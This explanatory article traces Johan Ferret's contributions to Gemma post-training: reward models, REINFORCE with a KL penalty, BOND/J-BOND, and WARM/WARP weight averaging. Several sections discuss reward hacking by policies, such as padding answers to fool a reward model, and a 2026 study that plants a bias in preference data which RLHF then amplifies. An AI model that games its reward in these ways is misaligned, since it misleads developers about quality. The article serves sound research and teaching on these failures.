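# Johan Ferret's contributions to Gemma post-training and RLHF at Google DeepMind

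## Ferret's role and the first Gemma training recipe (to March 2024)

Johan Ferret is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and in recent years he has applied it mostly to language models. His name appears on the technical reports for Gemma, a family of language models that the lab has released since 2024. Gemma models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and modify them.

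Post-training is the later training that turns a language model from a text predictor into an assistant. Ferret's best-known work is on one part of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ferret co-wrote three papers on improving this procedure. WARM and WARP average the parameters of several models, and BOND trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers.

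The Gemma reports have long author lists, and their statements about safety and openness are the Gemma Team's, not necessarily Ferret's personal views.

### From credit assignment to language models

According to his personal page, Ferret earned an engineering degree from Télécom Paris and a master's in machine learning from École Polytechnique, worked for two years as a research engineer at DreamQuark, and then did a doctorate split between Google Brain, then a Google AI research group, and Inria Lille, part of France's national computer science institute. Olivier Pietquin and Philippe Preux supervised his thesis, *On Actions that Matter: Credit Assignment and Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning*.

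Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward that arrives late. A chess player who makes forty moves and learns only that she lost will improve slowly if she blames every move equally, since most of them were fine. RLHF has the same problem because the language model chooses hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another, and the reward model typically gives a single number for the whole answer.

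The earliest language-model paper on Ferret's list dates from 2023, and he shared first authorship with Paul Roit and Lior Shani. The team trained a summarisation model with reinforcement learning, where the reward was another model's judgement of whether the source text supports the summary. Human evaluators judged the summaries more faithful to their sources, but the team warned that this improvement could come with summaries that convey less or copy more of the original wording. Ferret also co-wrote *RLAIF*, on replacing the human feedback in RLHF with feedback from an AI model. His profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, also lists a 2025 paper on "teacher hacking" in distillation, the training of one model to reproduce another's outputs.

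Ferret's page is undated and still mentions Bard, the chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in early 2024. The most recent dated evidence of his position is the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026), which lists him as a core contributor.

### What the credits show

The first Gemma report, *Gemma* (2024), lists Ferret under "Contributors", a long list ordered alphabetically by first name, rather than among the ten core contributors. The version revised for Gemma 1.1, an updated release, has twelve core contributors, ending with Léonard Hussenot and Pier Giuseppe Sessa, and still lists Ferret under "Contributors".

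His position in the author lists then changed quickly. In *Gemma 2* (2024) he is listed tenth of 28 core contributors, though only the first four are starred as equal contributors. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) he is listed second and is one of sixteen starred co-first authors. The core list for Gemma 4 is alphabetical again, so his place in it shows only that he was a core contributor.

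None of these lists includes people's tasks. The best public evidence of Ferret's role is *RecurrentGemma* (2024), the report on a sibling model that replaces the usual attention mechanism with a more efficient mix of recurrence and local attention. Its byline lists the Griffin, RLHF and Gemma teams, with Sessa, Robert Dadashi, Hussenot, Ferret, Sertan Girgin and Olivier Bachem on the RLHF team. So Ferret worked on RLHF for at least one released model of the Gemma family. According to the report, RecurrentGemma's instruction tuning followed an approach similar to Gemma's, and all six RLHF team members appear in the Gemma report's credits. It is reasonable to infer that the same group did RLHF for Gemma itself, but neither report states this.

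It is clearer who led Gemma post-training. Dadashi writes on his homepage that he has led it since late 2023, and that he previously built the RLHF layer of the first version of Bard. Hussenot, who like Ferret did his doctorate between Google Brain and Inria Lille, writes that he leads the Gemma post-training team. The Gemma 3 credits list both men as technical leads. Ferret describes himself as "contributing to" Bard, Gemini and Gemma, and claims no leading role in any of them.

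Author lists generally don't show who wrote which code, who chose the algorithm, or how many months anyone spent on the work. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on a set of medical models that Google built from Gemma 3, also lists Ferret as a contributor. His name appears in a block that follows the Gemma 3 core list in almost the same order: Aishwarya Kamath, Ferret, Shreya Pathak, Nino Vieillard, Ramona Merhej and so on. The MedGemma team most likely credited the people behind the base model as a group, so Ferret may have done no medical work.

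### Supervised fine-tuning

The first Gemma models came in two sizes, which the team called 2B and 7B after their approximate parameter counts in billions. The team released each as a raw text predictor and as a post-trained assistant. Post-training had two stages, and it opened with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT minimises

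$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss falls as the model gives each next token of the example a higher probability.

The examples were English text, some written by people and some synthetic. The team filtered out synthetic examples that were duplicates or contained personal information, toxic output, or answers in which a model misidentified itself. They also included subsets that encourage hedging, refusals and attribution to the supplied context, and found that these improved factuality scores without harming other measures.

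The team used a larger model as a judge to choose between candidate data mixtures. For each prompt in a set held out from training, they generated one answer from the model under test and one from a baseline model, shuffled the two, and had the judge pick the better one. Separate prompt sets covered instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety.

A known limit of imitation, described in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), is that a model can learn to reproduce the answers in a prepared dataset without learning which answers people find good. SFT never shows the model an answer marked as bad. It also needs somebody to produce the good answer first, even though judging an essay is much easier than writing one.

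### The reward model

RLHF starts from comparisons. For Gemma, human raters saw two answers to the same prompt and picked the one they preferred. The team then fitted a reward model $r(x, y)$, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

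$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward answer's chance is 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula's predictions depend only on the gaps between the rewards of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every answer's reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The size of a gap reflects how reliably raters agree, not necessarily how much better one answer is. If nearly everyone slightly prefers the version with tidier formatting, the gap should be large.

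The team said the preference data was English-only but did not disclose the number of comparisons, the size of the reward model or the instructions given to raters.

### REINFORCE with a KL penalty

With the reward model in place, the SFT model becomes the policy, the usual name for a model while reinforcement learning is training it. In the first version of the *Gemma* report, the team described the algorithm as a variant of REINFORCE with a penalty based on KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). They described it in words only. In its standard form the objective is

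$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of training prompts and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards high scores. The second charges the policy for moving away from the SFT model, which serves as the anchor. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, so each answer has its own share of the bill. Say the SFT model would have given some answer with probability 1% and the policy now gives it with probability 10%. The log ratio is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ that answer loses 0.23 of reward.

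REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is about the simplest way to optimise such an objective. One step goes like this:

1. Take a prompt and let the policy write an answer.
2. Score the answer with the reward model and subtract the KL charge.
3. Subtract a baseline, for instance the average score of other recent answers. (This is a common addition. The team did not disclose whether their variant had one.)
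4. If the result is positive, change the parameters so that every token in the answer becomes more likely in its context. If it is negative, make every token less likely.

The last step assigns credit crudely, because a single number raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer, whether the sentence it belongs to is good or bad. The method still works because the noise averages out over many answers.

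The choice of $\beta$ matters more than it might seem. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the SFT model and their rewards differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as often as the other, which matches the raters' predicted preference of 73%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost always gives an answer that only a mild majority of raters are predicted to prefer. The team did not publish the $\beta$ it used.

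### Reward hacking and the check against it

That amplification helps when the reward model is right, but the policy amplifies a one-point error by the same factor. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high score from the reward model without giving better answers. For example, if the better answers in the comparison data also tended to be longer, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy can raise its score by padding its answers. Reinforcement learning makes such errors hard to avoid because the policy keeps producing answers unlike those the raters compared, and it learns to favor the ones that score well, whether or not they are better.

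The KL penalty helps only indirectly. It limits how far the policy can move but doesn't measure quality, so it penalizes real improvements and hacks alike. The Gemma Team therefore added a check from outside the reward model. As in the SFT stage, a larger model compared the policy's answers side by side with those of baseline models. The team used these comparisons to set hyperparameters (training settings such as $\beta$) and to mitigate reward hacking. Presumably, the reasoning was that if the reward keeps rising while the judge stops preferring the new answers, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model, and the team can stop earlier or strengthen the penalty.

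This check is sensible, but its obvious weakness is that the judge is itself a trained model. If it also scores long answers higher, the check will miss padding. The team tried to keep the judge's verdicts close to human preferences by giving it rubrics and having it reason before deciding. The policy also never trains against the judge directly. The judge only influences a limited number of the developers' choices, which leaves much less room for exploitation. However, the report doesn't include curves of reward against judged quality or describe any hack that the check caught.

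### Results against Mistral 7B

The team went back to human evaluators to test the finished models. The evaluators compared Gemma's answers with those of Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, on about 1,000 held-out prompts covering creative writing, coding and following instructions.

| Model | Win / tie / loss | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 42.5% / 18.4% / 39.1% | 51.7% | 49.6–53.8% |
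| Gemma 2B | 32.7% / 17.8% / 49.5% | 41.6% | 39.5–43.7% |

The win rate counts each tie as half a win. For Gemma 7B the interval includes 50%, so the result is best read as a draw with Mistral 7B. Gemma 7B also had a slight advantage in size. With its unusually large vocabulary, it has 8.5 billion parameters, while Mistral 7B has a little over 7 billion. The 2B result is arguably more impressive, since that model lost by a fairly modest margin to an opponent almost three times as large.

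Neither number isolates the effect of RLHF, because the comparison is between two companies' complete products, which differ in pre-training data, architecture and other ways. The team wrote that both SFT and RLHF were important for the final performance, but the report has no win rate for an SFT-only Gemma, which readers would need to judge how much RLHF added. The results for RecurrentGemma, the model with Ferret's most specific credit, don't show this either. Its 2B version reached 43.7% against the same Mistral model on a similar set of prompts, with an interval that overlaps Gemma 2B's, and it differs from Gemma 2B in architecture and amount of pre-training.

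The first version of the Gemma report cites neither WARM nor BOND. The missing BOND citation means little, because that paper came out only in July 2024. WARM had been public since January, two months before the report, so the team could have cited it if they had used it. Its absence is still weak evidence, since companies do leave things out. But up to March 2024, no public document connects any of Ferret's three methods to a released Gemma model. The recipe as the team described it used a Bradley-Terry reward model and REINFORCE with a KL penalty, which was by then close to standard RLHF.

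## Distilling best-of-N sampling: BOND and Gemma 1.1 (April to July 2024)

Gemma 1.1, released in April 2024, is the earliest Gemma release that a public document links to one of Ferret's methods. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) made the link public three months later in *BOND* (best-of-N distillation), which describes the training method. Ferret is the fourth of the paper's twenty authors.

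### Why best-of-N works and what it costs

Best-of-N sampling improves a model's answers without further training. The model generates N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Take some answer $y$, and let $p$ be the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score worse than $y$. Best-of-N returns $y$ if one of the draws is $y$ and the other N − 1 all score worse, which has probability $p^{N-1}$. Any of the N draws can be the winning one, so

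$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, N\, p^{N-1},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model. With N = 4, a median answer has a weight of $4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$, so it comes up half as often as before. An answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of about 2.9. At the 10th percentile the weight is 0.004, so best-of-4 almost never returns such an answer.

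This is the continuous form, which assumes that no two draws are the same. Real answers are strings of tokens and can repeat, so the exact formula replaces the factor N with a correction between 1 and N. Sessa and colleagues found that the correction made little difference in practice.

The formula also shows why best-of-N is a strong baseline. No answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model, whereas the exponential weights of ordinary RLHF have no fixed upper limit, so one answer with an extremely high reward can end up with most of the probability. Best-of-N also improves answers a lot while staying close to the reference model. By the reward model's scores, a best-of-4 answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model 80% of the time, at a KL divergence of $\ln 4 - 3/4 \approx 0.64$. For best-of-16, the figures are 94% and about 1.84.

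Best-of-N sampling requires whoever runs the model to generate N answers for every one they use, and to run the reward model as well. The extra computation is especially a drawback for small open-weight models, which people often choose because they need little compute.

### Best-of-N as a kind of RLHF

BOND moves this cost into training. The aim is a policy whose single answers have the same distribution as the winners of best-of-N.

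It turns out that ordinary RLHF already aims at this distribution if one picks the right reward. Recall that the optimal RLHF policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Set the reward to $r = \log p$ and the strength to $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, and this becomes

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{(N-1)\log p} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, p^{N-1},$$

which is the best-of-N distribution up to a constant. So N does the job of the KL strength. Best-of-4 corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$ and best-of-16 to $\beta = 1/15$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

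Unlike a raw reward-model score, the reward $\log p$ depends only on how an answer ranks among the reference model's answers, so rescaling the reward model's scores without reordering them doesn't change it. It is also much steeper at the bottom than at the top. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward by 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the very best answer. A policy that maximises $\log p$ therefore gains much more from avoiding bad answers than from turning good ones into excellent ones.

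The exact value of $p$ is unknown during training, but it can be estimated simply by drawing some answers from the reference model, scoring them, and finding the fraction that the policy's answer matches or beats. Sessa and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict $p$ from the prompt and the answer, which worked about as well.

### Forward and backward KL

BOND pulls the policy towards the best-of-N distribution, so it needs a measure of how far apart the two are. KL divergence is the obvious choice, but it isn't symmetric, and minimizing it in each direction leads to a different policy.

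Suppose the best-of-N winners for some prompt are half short answers and half detailed ones, and the policy has learned to give only the short ones. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over best-of-N's answers. The policy never gives half of them, so the divergence is infinite. The backward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{BoN}})$, averages over the policy's own answers. All of them are plausible best-of-N winners, so the divergence can be as low as $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Minimising the forward KL therefore makes a policy cover everything that best-of-N might return, though it may also spread to mediocre answers, while minimising the backward KL concentrates the policy on likely winners but can reduce variety.

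The two directions also call for different training steps. Minimising the forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N winners. For the backward KL, the gradient is the same, up to a constant factor, as that of REINFORCE with $\log p$ as the reward and $1/(N-1)$ as the KL strength. BOND minimises a weighted mix of both, the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}).$$

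With $\lambda = 0.5$, half of each update imitates good answers and half is reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts.

### A moving anchor

N is hard to choose because the policy soon stops improving if N is too small and starts to over-optimise the reward model if N is too large. A large N also amplifies small errors in the estimate of $p$, since the formula raises $p$ to the power N − 1, and every imitation example requires N samples.

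The way around this is to take small steps from a moving starting point. Best-of-2 gives an answer the weight $2p$. Among best-of-2 winners, the share scoring below that answer is $p^2$, because both draws had to be worse. Applying best-of-2 again therefore multiplies the weight by $2p^2$, giving $4p^3$, the weight under best-of-4. The steps compound, so ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024.

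Iterative BOND uses this idea to train the policy to imitate best-of-2 sampling from an anchor model, which starts as a copy of the reference model. After a while, the current policy becomes the new anchor, and the process repeats.

Sessa and colleagues relate this to iterated amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others in which a model gets extra computation or help and is then trained to reproduce the improved behaviour on its own. The parallel is limited because iterated amplification was meant to help people supervise tasks that are too hard for them to judge directly, while BOND relies on a fixed reward model that doesn't improve as the policy does.

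### J-BOND, the practical version

Estimating $p$ well takes many samples, and generating text is the slowest part of this kind of training. J-BOND (the J stands for Jeffreys) makes do with three answers per prompt. One training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes one answer and the anchor writes two. The reward model scores all three.
2. The policy takes a supervised step towards the better of the anchor's two answers. This is the forward part.
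3. The policy's own answer gets a reward of $-\log 16 \approx -2.77$ if it scores worse than both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. After subtracting a KL charge for distance from the anchor, the policy takes a REINFORCE step. This is the backward part.
4. An optional extra KL penalty, of strength $\gamma$, holds the policy closer to the anchor.
5. The anchor's parameters move a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the policy's. The anchor is thus a running average of past policies, as in WARP.

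The odd-looking number in step 3 stands in for $\log p$. With only two anchor answers, a direct estimate of $p$ could only be 0, ½ or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. J-BOND replaces it with a penalty that is right on average for a typical answer. An answer at quantile $p$ of the anchor's distribution loses to both anchor answers with probability $(1-p)^2$. For a median answer that is 0.25, so its average reward is

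$$0.25 \times (-\log 16) = -\log 2 = \log 0.5,$$

just as the theory requires. At other quantiles the match is only approximate:

| Quantile of the policy's answer | Exact reward, $\log p$ | J-BOND reward on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 25% | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 75% | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The approximation is good except among the very worst answers, which J-BOND penalizes less than it should in theory. It still gives bad answers large penalties and treats good answers about the same. Sessa and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy when its answer beat one anchor answer and lost to the other, but saw no gain.

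### The experiments

The first tests used XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was a small version of T5, an older Google language model, and the reward came from a factual-support model of the same kind as in Ferret's 2023 paper with Roit and Shani. The team trained with forward KL only, backward KL only and an equal mix, for N = 4, 8 and 16, using 16 samples per prompt to estimate $p$. The equal mix reduced both divergences and raised the answers' quantiles about as much as backward KL alone did. Forward KL alone raised them less.

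A second XSum test compared fixed N with a moving anchor that the team updated every 1,000 steps. The reward levelled off with fixed N, sooner for smaller N, but kept rising with the moving anchor. Both approaches gave about the same reward at any given distance from the reference model, so the moving anchor's advantage is that it can move further from that model, and reach a higher reward, using few samples.

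The tests more relevant to Gemma used the 2B and 7B models, conversational prompts and a large reward model. On the 7B model, averaging the anchor gave the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with a much lower KL divergence. On the 2B model, a faster-moving anchor raised the reward faster, and the optional KL penalty slowed the policy's drift and improved the reward at a given KL.

The main experiment compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Gemma 7B. REINFORCE used two samples per prompt, each serving as the baseline for the other, and the team ran it with KL penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Its results depended heavily on the penalty, with stronger penalties reducing both reward and drift. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL grew roughly linearly, and it achieved higher reward at a given KL than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

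This is decent evidence that J-BOND uses KL more efficiently than REINFORCE, but the four KL strengths are a factor of ten apart, so a better REINFORCE setting may lie between them. J-BOND also generates three answers per prompt, while REINFORCE generates two. Developers using J-BOND don't have to choose a KL strength in advance, but they still have to choose how fast the anchor moves and when to stop.

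### Does BOND resist reward hacking?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND's reward is more robust to reward hacking than the usual one, because it depends only on ranks and mainly discourages bad answers. Using ranks should help somewhat when a reward model gives one peculiar answer an absurdly high score, because ordinary RLHF optimizes for the score itself, while BOND only counts the answer as ranked first. But ranks don't help when the order is wrong. If the reward model scores padded answers highest, BOND will train the policy to pad its answers.

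The curves of reward against KL can't show whether J-BOND resists reward hacking better than REINFORCE. The plotted reward comes from the same reward model that the policy is trained against, so a successful hack raises the curve just as a real improvement does. A lower KL at the same reward is only weak evidence of less hacking, since KL measures distance from the reference policy, not quality. A proper test would track an independent measure of quality, such as human judgements, as the reward rises, and check whether the two diverge later for J-BOND than for REINFORCE.

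In the version of the paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) report that J-BOND also beat REINFORCE in side-by-side comparisons of answers and on public benchmarks. This makes it less likely that the extra reward came entirely from reward hacking. It doesn't establish the conjecture that J-BOND leads to less reward hacking than REINFORCE at the same level of reward.

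Theoretical work gives a reason for caution about repeating the best-of-N step many times. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyses repeated best-of-N as a game in which each policy is optimised to outscore the other. Without any pull back to the original model, the process converges to an equilibrium of that game, which in practice is a policy that gives only the answers the reward model scores highest. Mixing a little of the original model back in at every round leads instead to a compromise between outscoring the other policy and staying close to the original. J-BOND as published has no such pull, since both of its KL penalties are relative to the moving anchor. The theory covers exact best-of-N and not J-BOND's rough estimates, but the steadily growing KL on Gemma 7B fits it. If the reward model has flaws, J-BOND training will presumably exploit them eventually, and stopping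 early is the main protection.

### Tests by other groups

At about the same time, Amini, Vieira and colleagues also trained a policy to match the best-of-N distribution, using only the backward KL and no moving anchor (*Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, 2025). In their experiments on controlled text generation, the method was on the reward-KL frontier more often than other alignment methods, meaning that no alternative gave more reward for the same KL. This supports the basic idea of distilling best-of-N, though again mostly in terms of reward.

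Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind tested a variant of J-BOND against their own algorithm, WIND. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, using a model that compares pairs of answers as the judge. Between the first and third rounds, the J-BOND variant fell from 77.7 to 77.4 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and from 7.86 to 7.78 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10. Its scores on a maths test and a general knowledge test barely moved. WIND's scores all rose or held steady, and it finished ahead on all four tests, though by only 0.04 points on general knowledge.

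These declines are small, and the researchers who implemented the J-BOND variant were proposing a rival method. Their results table also has no row for Llama before training, so readers can't tell whether J-BOND helped overall. Still, the results don't show the continuous improvement that J-BOND made on Gemma when measured by reward.

Yang and colleagues also call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" because each round needs several samples per prompt. The criticism is fair for the general method, which takes 16, but less convincing for J-BOND, which takes three and which Google used to train several released models.

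### From J-BOND to released models

Sessa and colleagues state in the July 2024 version of *BOND* that J-BOND was the algorithm behind both sizes of Gemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma, as well as CodeGemma 1.1, a version of Gemma for programming. The main text of the ICLR version omits this statement.

The method was therefore in use before it became public in July. Warkentin and Fine (2024) announced Gemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma on 9 April 2024 in *Gemma Family Expands with Models Tailored for Developers and Researchers*, but mentioned only "performance improvements" in Gemma 1.1. That spring, the Gemma team revised the *Gemma* report, replacing its earlier description of a REINFORCE variant with "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm". The *RecurrentGemma* team mentioned "a novel RLHF algorithm", but neither team identified the algorithm.

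*CodeGemma* gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. According to the CodeGemma Team (2024), the instruction-tuned 7B model of 3 May differs from its April predecessor in its reinforcement learning algorithm, "based on Gemma 1.1", and in how the team generated synthetic data. The new version solved 60.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python programming test, up from 56.1%, and 47.3% of grade-school maths problems, up from 41.2%. Because both changed at once, it isn't possible to say how much of the improvement came from J-BOND. The team also thanks seven people, including Ferret, for their help with reinforcement learning, and all seven co-wrote *BOND*. Together with the RecurrentGemma credits, this makes it very likely that Ferret helped apply the method as well as write it up.

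For Gemma 1.1 itself, the team repeated its human evaluation of instruction following against Mistral 7B. RecurrentGemma 9B went through a similar one.

| Model | Win / tie / loss | Win rate | 95% interval | Gemma 1.0, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52.2% / 18.1% / 29.8% | 61.2% | 59.3–63.0% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 37.1% / 15.8% / 47.1% | 45.0% | 43.1–46.9% | 41.6% |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | 50.1% / 18.3% / 31.5% | 59.3% | 57.4–61.2% | – |

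The 7B model went from a draw with Mistral to a clear win. The 2B model gained only 3.4 points, and its interval slightly overlaps the old one.

J-BOND may not account for all of Gemma 1.1's improvement, because the release notes on Google's *gemma-1.1-2b-it* model card list other changes too. Google attributes "substantial gains" in quality, coding, factuality, instruction following and multi-turn conversation to "a novel RLHF method", but it also fixed a bug in multi-turn conversations and stopped the model from always opening with "Sure,". Evaluators could well have noticed that habit, so removing it might have won some comparisons by itself. No public comparison changes only the algorithm, but the RecurrentGemma result suggests that post-training mattered a great deal. Before post-training, RecurrentGemma 9B scored slightly below Gemma 7B on average across standard benchmarks, yet after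 J-BOND it did far better against Mistral than Gemma 1.0 had.

*Gemma 2*, from June 2024, reports using "a similar RLHF algorithm as Gemma v1.1". Gemma 1.1 used J-BOND, so Gemma 2 presumably used something close to it. This is an inference from two documents, though, and "similar" could cover anything from new settings to a substantial redesign. The team did specify that it used a different reward model, about ten times larger than the policy and more oriented towards multi-turn conversation. The reward model is a natural thing to improve for a method like J-BOND, because the quality of its rankings limits how good the policy can become.

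## Averaging model weights: WARM, WARP, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 (2024 to 2026)

Training several reward models and averaging their parameters is one way to improve a reward model's rankings with fairly little compute. In 2024, Ferret co-wrote the papers WARM (January), which averages reward models, and WARP (June), which averages policies.

### Why averaging works at all

A model's parameters are a list of numbers, and averaging two models means averaging their lists entry by entry. This usually produces a useless model when the two networks were trained from scratch, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Two networks can also do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so the average mixes unrelated units.

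Fine-tuned models are different if they share the same pre-training. Fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short way, so the models remain close enough to average. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. For two reward models with parameters $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, state it as

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

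where Acc is the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. So the halfway model should be at least as accurate as its two parents are on average. This is an observation, not a theorem, and it fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random parameters.

### WARM: one reward model from several

WARM (weight averaged reward models) starts from an SFT model with an added final layer that outputs the reward. The developers fine-tune M copies on the same comparisons and average the results:

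$$\phi_{\mathrm{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i.$$

Averaging helps only if the copies differ, so each training run uses a different data order and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. Runs can also start from different checkpoints of the same SFT run.

An ensemble, the older alternative to WARM, keeps all M reward models and averages their scores. Scoring each of the policy's answers takes M times the memory and computation of WARM, which needs only one model. The two methods give nearly the same scores when the models' weights are close together, because a network's output is approximately linear for small changes in its weights.

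The weight average and the ensemble differ more when some of the training labels are wrong. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels, the weight average memorised fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble did. It was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs but better on summaries from models whose outputs weren't in the training data.

A simplified model explains why. Suppose each run has probability $p$ of learning some feature, such as a preference for bullet points. In a large ensemble, the feature contributes to the reward with weight $p$. In a weight average, its weight is $p^2$, because the layers that detect the feature do so at strength $p$ and the final layer also uses it at strength $p$. A feature that one run in five learns has weight 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in WARM, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight of 1.

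The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts for summarisation. As in *RLAIF*, the team used a large version of PaLM, an older Google language model, to pick the better of two summaries. Small PaLM models were the reward models and policies. The team trained the policies with REINFORCE and checked for reward hacking with a separate, larger reward model. The scores it gave the policies rose at first and later collapsed. Averaging more reward models raised the scores and delayed the collapse, and even two averaged models did better than an ensemble of two.

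The best policy, trained against an average of six reward models, beat the SFT model in 99.8% of comparisons and a policy trained against the best single reward model in 79.4%. This effect is large given that averaging two reward models improved accuracy on unfamiliar summaries by less than a percentage point. Small errors in a reward model presumably matter much more once a policy has been exploiting them for thousands of training steps.

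The same PaLM model labelled the training data and judged these comparisons. This makes the comparisons a good test for reward hacking, since the reward models were trained to predict that model's choices, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the summaries. The team also limited the ensemble to two members to save computation, so the 79.4% doesn't show how WARM compares with an ensemble of six.

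### A bias that every reward model learns

Ramé and colleagues warned that WARM can't remove a bias that all the reward models share. If each of them relies on length, the averaged model will too. In the simplified model, this is the case where $p = 1$.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM on a bias of this kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to link a harmless quirk, mentioning "AI", to quality. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting training pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. GPT-4.1 didn't favour the word itself, but the labels record only which answer it preferred, so a reward model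 trained on them learns to reward the word as well as the quality.

With an ordinary reward model, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. WARM didn't prevent this:

| Reward model | Highest share of answers mentioning "AI" | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |

InfoRM and RRM, two other designs meant to resist reward hacking, limited the bias but also lost much of the improvement in quality.

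The result shows that WARM isn't a general defence against unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't refute the original claims, which concern random label errors and the quirks of individual runs. Here the labels correctly identified the better answer, and every run could learn the same correlation. An unbiased reward model wouldn't have been enough either. Hahm and colleagues tried four external reward models that preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar, and best-of-N sampling still amplified the bias, because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained the word.

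They also built the link between quality and bias deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. It might matter even if it is uncommon, because when they mixed such pairs into ordinary preference data, a 5% share was enough to produce similar amplification.

### WARP: averaging policies

*WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) addresses the trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the SFT model. A strong KL penalty limits how much the policy improves, while a weak one lets it hack the reward. WARP averages weights at three points in each round of training.

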